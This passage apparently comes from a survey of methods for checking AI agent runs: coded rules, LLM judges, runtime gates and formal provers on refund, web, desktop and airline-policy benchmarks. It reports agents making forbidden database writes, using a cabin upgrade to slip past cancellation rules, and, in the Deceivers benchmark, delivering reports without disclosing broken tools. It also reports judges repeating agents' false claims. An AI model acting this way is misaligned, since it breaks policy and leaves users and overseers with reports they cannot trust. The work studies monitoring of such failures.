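Mohammadi compared these rules with four learned critics. Three used the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. One read only the request and the final reply, one read every step and had to check each against the procedure, and one took the majority of three such step-by-step verdicts. The fourth used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, for the step-by-step check. The table shows the share of each type of fault that each critic flagged.

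| Fault | Eight rules | 14B, reply only | 14B, every step | 14B, three votes | 8B, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 0% | 34% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Invented argument | 100% | 34% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Skipped check | 100% | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ignored result | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Early stop | 100% | 100% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Invented promise | 0% | 50% | 18% | 16% | 100% |
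| *Clean runs flagged* | 0% | 33% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

### Why two faults escaped the rules

The rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two. In a wrong-tool fault, the agent looks up the order a second time. This breaks no rule, because the order number comes from the request, so the argument is in the pool, and the agent still checks eligibility before it pays. No rule mentions the refund policy, so the checker reports nothing when the agent never reads it.

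The rules miss an invented promise because they check only that a reply exists and comes last, not what it says. In one planted sentence, the agent tells the customer that it has also cancelled "the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the run mentions a subscription. This gap is harder to close than the one for the policy lookup. A programmer could require the lookup in a line or two of code, but checking promises would first require identifying what free text claims.

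### Why the judges' scores need the last row

The 8B judge flagged 397 of the 400 traces, including all 100 clean runs, so its verdict gives almost no information about whether a trace contains an error.

The judge that read only the reply has a less obvious version of the same problem. Four of the fault types don't change the reply, so the judge saw the same text with and without the fault. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. Its flags depended on the kind of request: it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds but none of the 50 correct escalations for expired, non-refundable or wrongly claimed orders. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the share of originals that a critic flags from the share of faults it flags. By this measure the judge scored zero on all four types, 0.66 on early stops and 0.16 on invented promises. With the same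 prompt but a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the four undetectable types.

The 14B model did far better when it read every step. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, about 40% of its alarms would be false.

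The judge's perfect score on wrong-tool faults also needs a qualification, because its prompt describes the exact error that Mohammadi planted. The prompt defines each type of fault, and its example of a wrong tool is looking up the order twice when the agent needed the policy. The rules included no description of this error.

The instructions also affected which errors the model caught. In a later experiment, the same model read every step but was told to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason. It still caught every skipped check and ignored result, but only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools.

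The step-by-step judge also missed most of the invented promises, even though its prompt defined that fault. Of the four versions of the planted sentence, it flagged the one about a voucher all eight times it appeared, but the other three only once in 42 appearances combined. In one case it found all six steps in order and passed the cancelled subscription with a stated confidence of 0.92. Taking three votes tripled the time per trace to 30 seconds and didn't help, because the three verdicts mostly shared the same mistake. The rules caught none of these faults, so running them alongside the judge would still have missed 41 of the 50.

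### A ninth rule

Mohammadi then wrote a rule to catch the missed wrong-tool faults. It requires the script's exact sequence: find the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the ordered product, check eligibility, refund or escalate once, and reply. The rule caught all 50 wrong-tool faults. It raised no false alarms on the clean runs, but it could hardly have raised any, because the same script had produced all of those runs.

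Runs by a real agent were a harder test. Qwen2.5 14B handled 60 requests itself, and 47 of these runs passed the eight rules and ended in the right refund or escalation. The ninth rule flagged 27 of the 47. In 25 runs the agent escalated more than once, in 17 it escalated without checking eligibility, and in two it looked up the customer twice. (Some runs did more than one of these.)

Nobody reviewed the 47 runs by hand, so the number of false rejections is unknown, but it is at most 27. A looser version of the rule, which allows extra calls between the required ones, still flagged the 17 runs with no eligibility check, so the other ten broke the strict rule only by repeating a call. Whether the 17 were faulty depends on how one reads the procedure. It requires the check before money moves, and an escalation moves no money. But it also reserves escalation for ineligible customers, and an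 agent may or may not be able to identify them from the order alone.

Even on the reading least favourable to the agent, the strict rule rejects runs whose only flaw is a repeated call. This often happens when programmers extend a checker to cover more errors. They encode one correct route, and the rule then rejects other correct routes along with the error. A narrower rule, requiring only that the agent read the policy before refunding or escalating, might have avoided most of the mistaken rejections. It would catch all 50 planted faults. It could flag at most 17 of the 47 runs, because the other 30 contain every required call in the right order. Mohammadi did not test such a rule.

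*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) uses the looser design to test whether agents follow their own plans. Its checker requires an action matching each step of the declared plan, in the declared order, but ignores any extra actions in between. When a general-purpose agent received a plan as part of its prompt, between 12% and 68% of its runs passed, depending on the model and the benchmark. In ALFWorld, no model passed in more than 27% of its runs, although such agents completed 48% of the tasks, so many successful runs had apparently departed from the declared plan. A rule about order is therefore a poor test of whether an agent succeeded, even though it can establish that the agent followed its plan.

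The judge also did poorly on the 60 real runs. The other 13 had all stopped too early, according to the rules and a check of the outcome. A rerun of the step-by-step judge flagged only six of them, although it had flagged 44 of the 50 early stops that Mohammadi planted. In the seven it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution, whereas the planted early stops always ended with a holding message. The same model acted as agent and judge here, which may have led it to miss more.

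### Rules and a judge in one loop

Afoud and Wu (2026) ran a small pilot, *VReAct*, that put rules and judges inside the agent's loop instead of judging finished runs, as the refund study did. They counted what the rules and the judges each contributed. The agent answers questions by finding four linked facts in 20 paragraphs of text. In some settings it first splits the question into subtasks, and eleven rules check this plan before the agent carries it out.

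Nine of the plan rules concern structure. The plan must be readable, stay within a length limit and contain no duplicate subtasks. A subtask may not refer to its own result, to a later subtask's result or to a subtask that doesn't exist. The plan must also have a final step, every subtask must state the type of its result, and every tool must exist. The other two rules apply only to arithmetic questions and check that the calculation is a single expression and covers the numbers in the question. Seven further rules check answers, such as whether an answer exists, has the right type and isn't an error message from a tool.

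A plan can satisfy all eleven rules and still make no sense. One question asked for the son of the Italian navigator who explored the east coast of a certain continent for England. The second subtask in the agent's plan returned a person, but the third treated that result as a region and asked who had explored its east coast. The plan passed because each answer was present, of the right type and found in the text. Afoud and Wu propose a rule that compares the type one subtask produces with the type the next one needs, but they have not built it.

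Across all plan and answer checks, the rules rejected the agent's work 24 times, and eight of those rejections led to a correction. The judges rejected it three times, with one correction. A correction means that the agent's next attempt gave a different answer and the critic accepted it, though the new answer could still be wrong. Both success rates are one in three, but three rejections are too few to estimate the judges' true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 91%. The judges also saw only what the rules had already passed, so they had fewer errors left to find.

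These counts leave out the judge that reviewed whole plans, which rejected all five it saw. It usually objected that the plan did not guarantee that two things were the same, such as a person found in one step and a person needed in another. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so rewriting the plan could never meet this objection. The system then stopped planning and treated the question as a single task, and it answered four of the five questions correctly. In this pilot, the agent did worse with plans: it was right in one of the 12 runs that carried out a plan and in 12 of the 15 that didn't. The judge's rejections therefore helped, but a critic that rejected every plan would have helped just as much.

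The pilot supports very little beyond these descriptions. Its 47 runs cover only five questions and one model with 8 billion parameters. The agent with rules and no planner was correct in eight of ten runs, while agents without rules were never correct. However, the second pass over the questions repeated the first exactly, so the eight correct runs are four questions answered twice. The agents with rules also had a safeguard that stopped them from repeating a search, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this alone might explain why those agents did better.

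The agent once submitted a placeholder, three dots, as its final answer. All seven answer rules passed it, but a judge caught it. Afoud and Wu then added a rule for this error in three lines of code. They suggest using a judge during development, writing rules for the errors it repeatedly catches, and afterwards keeping it only for questions of meaning.

### Reading the application or the screen

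A complete record of clicks and screenshots can still omit the result of a desktop task, because the result may be in a file or setting that no screenshot shows. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, each with code that reads the result from the application itself. Depending on the application, the code opens the saved file, queries a database or uses a debugging interface.

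The researchers compared human verdicts on 120 finished runs with those of the code and an LLM judge. The code matched the human verdict on 113 runs, and the judge matched it on 95. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked out the steps that seemed relevant to each requirement, and examined the screenshots from those steps. It could also ask for more screenshots.

Its errors often came from details too small or too well hidden to appear in an image. In one task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The sheet looked almost right, but code that reads the cells finds the mistake. In another task, the decisive evidence was a terminal error message and a missing file, but a screenshot shows only the part of the terminal in view.

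The code originally agreed with people only about 85% of the time. To find its errors, the researchers had an agent carry out 450 simple tasks and compared the code's verdicts with those of a language model. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The researchers traced 76 of these disagreements to the code, and an automatic procedure repaired 68 of those. In one case, the code for the photo editor darktable looked for tags in a database file that no longer contained them, so it marked four of ten requirements as failed although the agent had met them all. The language model was a less accurate judge overall, but it could still expose errors in the code because the two made different mistakes.

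The choice of tasks also favoured the code, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that code could not fully check, for example because it could not tell whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joined two boxes. Such code does not always do so well. *SCALECUA* (2026) reports that its automatically generated checks agreed with expert reviewers on 82.5% of 160 runs, and on 78.0% of those from the desktop benchmark OSWorld.

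### Web tasks, where rules rejected good work

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) found a different pattern on web tasks. It compared experts' verdicts on 1,302 runs, from four agents on five benchmarks, with those of each benchmark's official rules and 12 LLM judges. The rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, while a GPT-4o judge passed 83.1%.

The rules were more reliable when they did pass a run. Of the runs they passed, 83.8% were real successes, compared with 69.8% for the GPT-4o judge, and no judge reached 70%. Rules therefore made the agents look worse than they were, and the judge made them look better. On WebArena, a set of realistic copies of shopping, forum and other sites, the measured success rates were:

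| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Both methods also put Qwen2.5-VL ahead of GPT-4o, which the experts ranked higher.

In a typical false rejection, an agent was asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the rule accepted only the park's name. The judge could handle different phrasings, but it tended to accept the agent's claims. When one agent wrote that it had applied a search filter, the judge repeated the claim, although no filter was on. Another agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge reported a purchase.

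### One correct result or many

Two differences between these studies explain most of the disagreement. The first is the evidence available to each critic. OpenComputer's code checked the contents of the cell, while its judge checked a picture of the sheet. In the Maine question, the rule and the judge both checked the agent's answer, so the rule's access to exact data gave it no advantage.

The other is how many correct results the rules allowed for. OpenComputer's tasks specify the final state in detail, down to file names and cell contents. The code checks only that state, so an agent can reach it with menus, keyboard shortcuts or a script. The Maine question also has a single correct answer, but it can be worded in many ways and the rule allowed only one. Mohammadi's ninth rule was similarly too strict about the order of the steps.

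A later audit fits this explanation. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. On WebArena, the rules had wrongly rejected five of 23 runs, mainly by matching answers too strictly. On WorkArena, where code checks the records in a business database, the rules had wrongly rejected none of 24. On OSWorld, where code also reads the final state, they had wrongly rejected eight of 57, because agents had found valid solutions that the rules didn't recognise. Rules that read the state directly can therefore still reject valid solutions if they list too few acceptable states. The samples are small, and the audit could not find false acceptances because it covered only recorded failures.

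Making the rules more lenient can let them pass replies that should fail. For example, WebArena has a lenient test that looks for the right answer anywhere in the reply. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that an agent could pass this test by listing everything on the page.

Rules also miss successes by newer agents. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, ran GPT-5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four settings and had people review the failures. The rules had missed 9 to 14 successes in each setting, or 16% to 25% of all the successes found. That is lower than the 44% in AgentRewardBench, but the tasks and reviewers were different.

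Judges have improved more clearly. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge that accepts only 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. The new judge writes a list of criteria from the task before it sees the run, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's own claims. Part of the gain may come from the underlying model, since the new judge uses GPT-5.2 and the earlier ones used o4-mini and GPT-4o. Like rules written by programmers, the judge's criteria can be too strict. During development, the model often added criteria that the task had never mentioned, which penalised agents that had done what the user asked.

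Another approach is to have a model inspect the application before deciding what to check. *VeriCUA* (2026) does this because scripts written without inspection may look for the result in the wrong place, as the darktable code did. On ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, it accepted 5.4% of failed runs, compared with 21.7% for scripts written without inspection and 24.8% for a judge working from images. It also accepted fewer of the successful runs, 60.0% compared with 72.5% for the scripts. It gave no verdict on 30% of the runs, and these counted as rejections.

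## Customer-service agents: checking actions against a written policy

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compares three verdicts on a run in which a customer asked an airline's chat agent to cancel a reservation. The airline's written policy forbade the cancellation, but the agent called the cancellation tool anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The benchmark's own scoring failed the run because the final database wrongly showed the booking as cancelled. An LLM judge that read the conversation passed it. A simple rule labelled it a "premature commitment" because the agent had changed data in a task that called for no change.

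The run comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a policy written in ordinary English. Some of the agent's tools only read data and others change it. Each task requires the agent either to make a change correctly or to refuse one (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). The agent has to apply the policy itself because some tools don't enforce it. For example, one cancellation tool checks only whether the reservation exists, so a forbidden cancellation goes through without an error (*Reason Less, Verify More*, 2026). The airline policy states twice that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules (*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, 2026).

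### Four evaluators and two people

Im ran 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks with two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. Each agent attempted each task three times under each of four gate settings, which makes 2,160 episodes. Four automatic evaluators scored all of them:

- The benchmark's scoring compares the final database and the required actions with a stored correct answer.
- The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the conversation and the tool calls.
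- The policy judge is the same model with the policy document added to its prompt.
- The boundary evaluator is a rule that compares two facts: whether the task calls for a write (a change to the database) and whether a write took place.

The two facts give four labels, of which "correct action" and "correct refusal" count as passes:

| | The agent wrote to the database | The agent wrote nothing |
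|---|---|---|
| The task calls for a write | correct action | missed action |
| The task calls for no write | premature commitment | correct refusal |

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the episodes without seeing the stored answers or any evaluator's verdict. They judged separately whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether its decision to write or not was right. They disagreed on at least one point in 62 episodes and settled their disagreements in a meeting.

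### A consistent and lenient judge

When the judge evaluated the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes, nearly always because it was too lenient when they disagreed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed. The GPT-4o judge in AgentRewardBench was also too lenient, though less so.

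The next table shows how six judges did on the episodes that people had labelled. All six read the full conversation. The first column of figures gives an estimate of how often each judge agreed with people about whether the agent had handled the request correctly.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
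| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

The policy document made almost no difference to the two older models. With it, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes but also rejected 40 of the 55 episodes in which people found nothing wrong. The two people who judged the episodes at first agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of them, and then decided to ignore any misstep that the agent had corrected by the end. The model may have been stricter partly because it read the policy literally and counted every misstep. In the main comparison, no evaluator agreed with people on compliance more often than a rule that always answers "compliant", which would agree 68.8%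 of the time.

The boundary evaluator's perfect score on the 11 forbidden writes shows little about its accuracy, because the rule could not have missed any of them. Im counted an episode among the 11 if people judged the agent's decision to write to be wrong and the task called for no write, and the rule flags every write in such a task. A fairer test is the full set of 53 episodes in which people judged the agent's decision about writing to be wrong. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. Most of the rule's misses were writes that the task called for but that had the wrong content or came at the wrong time. For example, an agent that exchanges the wrong item in an order gets the label "correct action".

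### The fact that the rule was given

The rule also had a large advantage because the benchmark supplied information about whether each task called for a write, while the judges had to infer this from the conversation. A company that deploys an agent doesn't have this information when a new customer request arrives.

Im suggests that a company could specify in advance, for each type of request, whether a write should follow. This would work for requests that never justify a change. But whether the airline must cancel a booking depends on when the customer booked, the cabin class and the insurance. Someone still has to apply the policy to the particular booking, which is the step the agent got wrong. The boundary evaluator is therefore useful for test runs with known answers, but much less useful for live conversations. The comparison shows how valuable one yes-or-no fact can be to a critic,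 but it is weak evidence that rules apply policies better than models do.

### Gates that read a shortened record

A separate experiment compared four gate settings, using a learned critic instead of a rule-based gate like the one in the household-robot system SAGE. Before each write, GPT-4.1-mini checked whether the write was justified, given the policy and a digest of the conversation. The first setting had no gate. In the second, the system recorded any objection and let the write proceed. In the third, the agent had up to two chances to revise a rejected write, and the last version went through even if it still failed. Only the fourth setting could block a write, by ending the episode if the last version still failed.

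Without gates, agents made forbidden writes in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%). Of these, 58 were in the airline domain, where the rate was 19.3%. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests another model-based gate on the same benchmark, classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as requiring a refusal. By that count, agents made a forbidden write in about 40% of the airline episodes that required a refusal.

The strictest gate did not significantly reduce these errors. In matched airline runs with GPT-4.1, nine forbidden writes disappeared and nine new ones appeared. With GPT-4.1-mini, 11 disappeared and four appeared, a difference that could be due to chance. In retail, there were almost no such errors to prevent, and the gate may have done harm. With GPT-4.1, 17 retail episodes changed from pass to fail on the boundary labels and four changed from fail to pass, but this difference was not significant after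 correction for the number of tests.

Im traced two of the failed retail episodes to the digest. It contained the last 20 messages, cut to 800 characters each, or only the last eight if the total exceeded 6,000 characters. In one episode, the agent tried to modify an order, which the policy allows while the order is pending. The order's status began at character 950 of the database's message, so the digest left it out. The gate rejected the write five times, mostly because the digest didn't confirm that the order was pending, and then ended the episode. In the other episode, the digest had shrunk and no longer showed the customer proving their identity. The gate flagged the customer as unauthenticated, and the agent gave up.

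The missing facts explain why the gate blocked valid requests. They are a weaker explanation for why forbidden airline writes got through, because airline messages were shorter and the digest cut fewer of them (27.5% of tool results, compared with 59.4% in retail). A more likely reason is that the gate ran on GPT-4.1-mini. When that model served as a judge, it passed nearly all the forbidden writes, even with the policy and the full conversation.

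A rule-based gate can avoid the digest by reading the database directly. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes one for the airline domain that checks each proposed write against coded rules and the current records. In 100 runs, it let through no write that broke its rules, but as with SAGE, compliance was judged by the gate's own rules. More usefully, the gate accepted all 49 writes in the benchmark's reference solutions when the researchers replayed them in order. In one live run, it blocked a flight change on a basic-economy booking because the agent had not upgraded the cabin first, as the reference solution does.

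### The same evidence for a rule and a model

Im's rule and judges worked from different information, whereas *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave a rule checker and an LLM checker the same input. The paper studied requirements that agents lose or alter as they pass work to one another. One agent lists the requirements in the user's request, two others each propose part of a solution, and a fourth combines the proposals into a decision. The tasks are small and artificial, with three settings to choose and two mandatory requirements.

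Each item on the list contains a sentence quoted from the request and a formula that code can test. Suppose a request sets limits on two departments' payments and adds that the limits may total at most 10. The item would contain that sentence and the formula $x + y \le 10$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two limits. The rule checker puts the chosen values into the formula. The LLM checker reads the same list and decision and gives its own verdict.

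In runs with Qwen3-8B where misleading text urged an agent to change or ignore a requirement, 61 first decisions broke a requirement. The rule checker flagged 48 of them (78.7%), and the LLM checker flagged 36 (59.0%). On 28 correct decisions from runs without such text, the rule checker raised 12 fewer false alarms than the LLM checker.

The rule checker missed violations because Qwen3-8B had copied a requirement into the list wrongly or left it out, so the code tested the wrong formula. When the researchers supplied a correct list, the system never carried out a decision that broke a requirement. Many of the unnecessary rejections happened because the model had recorded preferences as mandatory, as it did for 54 of the 139 listed items.

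Checking made the system safer mainly by making it give up more often. In runs without misleading text, the unchecked system carried out a decision that broke a requirement 56% of the time. The rule checker reduced this to 15% and the LLM checker to 19%. The share of correct decisions changed less, from 44% without a check to 48% with the rule checker and 35% with the LLM checker. The rule checker increased token use by 22%, mostly because every later prompt included the longer list. The LLM checker increased it by 52%.

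Two other models broke requirements more often with the rule checker than without a check. The rate rose from 2.8% to 11.1% of runs for gpt-oss-20b and from 8.3% to 16.7% for gemma-4-12b. At least for gpt-oss-20b, this happened because the code enforced formulas the model had written incorrectly. These models also made too few bad decisions (4 and 11) for a useful comparison of the two checkers, so the rule checker's 20-point lead is based on one small model.

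A rule checker will also enforce a forged requirement. When a program altered a requirement as it passed between agents, the system using Qwen3-8B broke the original requirement in 79% of runs, because the decision satisfied the altered formula. Chen and colleagues prevented this by adding a digital signature to the list of requirements. If anyone changes the list, the signature no longer matches and the system stops. A signature doesn't help if the list is wrong before signing. One misleading line in the original request raised the share of bad decisions from 15% to 38% with Qwen3-8B, and from 17% to 97% with gemma-4-12b.

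### From a policy sentence to a blocked call

A critic for live conversations has to determine from the policy and the booking whether the agent may change the database. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks the agent's plan against formal rules, then checks each action against them. Under the airline policy, for example, the agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that the customer has not flown any of its flights.

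The first step is to write the rule as a formula about tool calls:

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c' \in \text{NoFlown}:\quad c' \prec c,\quad rid(c') = rid(c),\quad result(c') = \text{true}.$$

For every cancellation $c$, there must be an earlier call $c'$ to the tool that checks for flown flights. Both calls must be for the same reservation number ($rid$), and the check must have returned "true", meaning no flight has been flown. The symbol $\prec$ means "comes before".

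Next, a language model writes a plan for the request in a small programming language. In simplified form, one faulty plan is:

```
look up reservation RES123
hours = time since booking
if hours <= 24: cancel RES123
else: refuse
```

The plan tests how old the booking is but never checks whether the customer has flown. Soteria detects this with Dafny, a program that tries to prove claims about other programs. Dafny converts a claim into logical formulas and passes them to the automatic solver Z3. VAL follows one sequence of actions from a known starting state, but this plan has two branches, and the booking's age is unknown until the agent looks it up. Dafny has to show that the rule holds whichever branch the agent takes.

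To make that possible, Soteria adds a log to the plan for each tool that the rules mention. Each call to the tool adds an entry with the call's position in the sequence, its inputs and its result. At each point where the plan can end, Dafny must prove that every entry in the cancellation log has a matching earlier entry in the log of flown-flight checks. On the branch that cancels, the cancellation log has one entry and the log of checks is empty, so the proof fails. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent has called any tool and tells the model which rule the plan broke. The model can retry up to eight times. A correct plan calls the flown-flight check after the lookup and cancels only if the check returns "true".

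The proof holds only if the tool descriptions are accurate, and Soteria accepts only plans without loops. The agent may also depart from the plan. A rule checker therefore checks every call before it runs. It adds the proposed call to the trace and tests the same formulas on the actual calls, which takes ordinary code and no solver. If the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it, the checker blocks the call and returns a message that the flown-flight check must come first. The agent runs the check, gets "true", and can then cancel.

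A gate can block a call but cannot force the agent to make one later, so it cannot enforce some rules. In another set of tasks, for example, the agent must read a file back after writing it. Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes this read, and examines the trace again when the task ends.

### What Soteria's results measure

He and colleagues tested four models on the 50 airline tasks. The "no violations" column gives the share of tasks that the unguarded agent completed without breaking any of Soteria's rules. Soteria had no violations.

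| Model | Completed, unguarded | Completed with no violations, unguarded | Completed with Soteria | Cost per task, unguarded and with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48% | 34% | 60% | $0.03, $0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 28% | 62% | $0.02, $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58% | 30% | 70% | $0.08, $0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 52% | 88% | $0.32, $0.80 |

The largest improvement was in retail, where the share of tasks Opus completed rose from 53.5% to 90.4%. Without Soteria, Opus often collected all the necessary facts and then transferred the customer to a person. The plan specified which write to make next.

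On 43 tasks from the Toolathlon benchmark involving files, documents and terminals, Opus and Haiku both completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without it (18.6% compared with 30.2% for Opus). Soteria was cheaper there, at $0.43 per task for Opus compared with $0.97, because each task needed only one plan, whereas in a conversation the model writes a new plan at every turn.

The gate accounts for most of the drop in violations. With unverified plans, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations in the airline tasks. Verifying the plans reduced this to 10, and adding a library of ready-made procedures brought it to 12. It fell to zero only with the gate. The procedures mainly helped the model write plans that Dafny could verify. It succeeded in 65 of 68 attempts with them and 38 of 60 without.

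It is less clear how much the plan adds to a good gate. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini, with three retries instead of eight, Soteria completed 50.8% of the airline tasks without a violation. AgentSpec, a rule-based gate without a plan, completed 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

He and colleagues also use the gate's own rules to count violations, so the count of zero shows compliance with the policy only if those rules capture the policy. There are 24 rules for the airline benchmark, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon, and each set took a few hours to write. A language model drafted the rules and the researchers checked them by hand, then corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

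The published list still seems to have gaps. One sample plan lets an insured customer cancel only for health or weather reasons, but the corresponding rule accepts any insured booking. Another rule allows compensation of $100 per passenger, the amount for a cancelled flight, or $50, the amount for a delayed one. No rule on the list requires the amount to match the type of disruption, so an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay without a recorded violation.

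The rules can also be stricter than the benchmark. In one task, an unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it without checking whether any of its flights had already been flown. He et al. regard the missing check as a violation and the upgrade as a workaround the policy does not permit. The run still received full marks on the benchmark because the final database was correct, so the benchmark's designers apparently considered the upgrade acceptable. Anyone writing rules for this policy has to choose between the two readings.

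A similar system, *LEANGUARD* (2026), has 45 rules for the 43 tools in τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom domains. The rules fill 583 lines of Lean, another language for computer-checked proofs. They cover only the part of each policy that checking tool calls can enforce, and two are stricter than the policy they come from.

### Facts from a model, logic from a prover

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny and Z3 to judge finished traces. A language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions and answers them from the trace, except where ordinary code can read the answer directly. The model also writes the conditions that the facts must meet, and the prover combines the facts and conditions into a verdict.

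One example is a request to book a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel stay starting on the day of arrival if the traveller flies. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that starts on 15 March. The $750 total is within budget, but the stay starts a day too early, so the prover rejects the trace.

However, the printed condition requires only that check-in be no earlier than arrival, so a stay starting on 18 March would pass even though the request rules it out. The prover cannot detect this mistake, just as VAL cannot detect a wrongly written goal. Zhou and colleagues likewise report that most of the remaining errors arise when the model breaks down the request or extracts facts from the trace.

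They compared FormalJudge with a plain LLM judge and with a judge that wrote and ran its own Python checks. All three used Claude Opus 4.5 and judged traces from seven agents. The average accuracies were:

| Benchmark | Plain judge | Judge with Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (unsafe actions) | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (deliveries, shops and travel) | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
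| Deceivers (made-up results) | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

Models supplied many of the reference answers. The main text describes a majority vote of three models, including Claude Opus 4.5. For VitaBench, the appendix names Claude Opus 4.5 alone, with extra time to reason and a ten-part checklist. In that case, the accuracy figures mostly measure how often Claude agreed with itself under different instructions, and a mistake it made both times would count as correct.

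The Deceivers labels are more independent because they come from the experiment's design. The agent has to read a file and report on it, and in half of the runs the researchers broke the file-reading tool or made it return irrelevant content. An agent deceives the user if it then delivers a full report without mentioning the problem. FormalJudge's main condition for deception is

$$\text{tool error} \;\wedge\; \text{substantive answer} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{problem disclosed}.$$

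This is almost the definition that the researchers used to label the runs. The plain judge was asked only whether the agent had been honest, so the 28-point gap partly measures the benefit of being given the definition. The questions are also easy enough for a small model to answer. With FormalJudge, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 detected deception by the 72-billion-parameter version with more than 90% accuracy.

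Zhou and colleagues credit the prover for the lead over Python, arguing that a script checks particular cases while Dafny proves a property for all possible inputs. This helps in Soteria, where a plan has branches the agent has not yet taken. But FormalJudge's prover receives one finished trace with every fact already fixed as true, false or a number, so a single line of Python could evaluate the condition above with the same result. The lead on Deceivers more likely comes from how each judge prompts the model. FormalJudge prompts it with 15 narrow questions, each with only the relevant part of the trace, while the Python judge's prompt lists three broad checks to cover in a single script.

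## Rules written by language models, and plans translated for checking

People wrote or corrected most of the rules behind the checkers described so far. Soteria's researchers needed a few hours to write each set of policy rules, and someone has to revise them whenever the tools or the policy change. A language model could do part of this work by translating each plan into a form that an existing checker accepts, or by writing the checker itself.

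### Translating the plan

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate English plans from the PlanBench benchmark into input for NuSMV, a program that tests whether a system has a given property. In the translation, each fact becomes a true-or-false variable, and a counter steps through the plan. An action changes its variables only if its preconditions hold. The goal becomes the formula $F(\text{goal})$, which means the goal holds at some point.

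If the Blocksworld tower plan is missing "put down C", the arm is still holding C when it should pick up B, so the pick-up action changes nothing. The remaining actions fail for similar reasons, the tower is never built, and NuSMV correctly rejects the plan.

A translation that followed this recipe exactly would still pass some invalid plans. Suppose the full plan contained an extra attempt to pick up A while the arm is holding C. VAL would reject the plan at that step, but in the translation the impossible action has no effect and the tower still gets built. A plan that builds the tower and then takes it apart would also pass, because the goal held at some point. A more careful translation would record every failed precondition and test the goal only at the end.

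The researchers also asked both models to judge the plans directly, without NuSMV:

| Model and method | No verdict | Accuracy | Accepted plans that were valid | Valid plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% | 45.54% |
| GPT-5, translation | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% | 93.34% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% | 67.99% |
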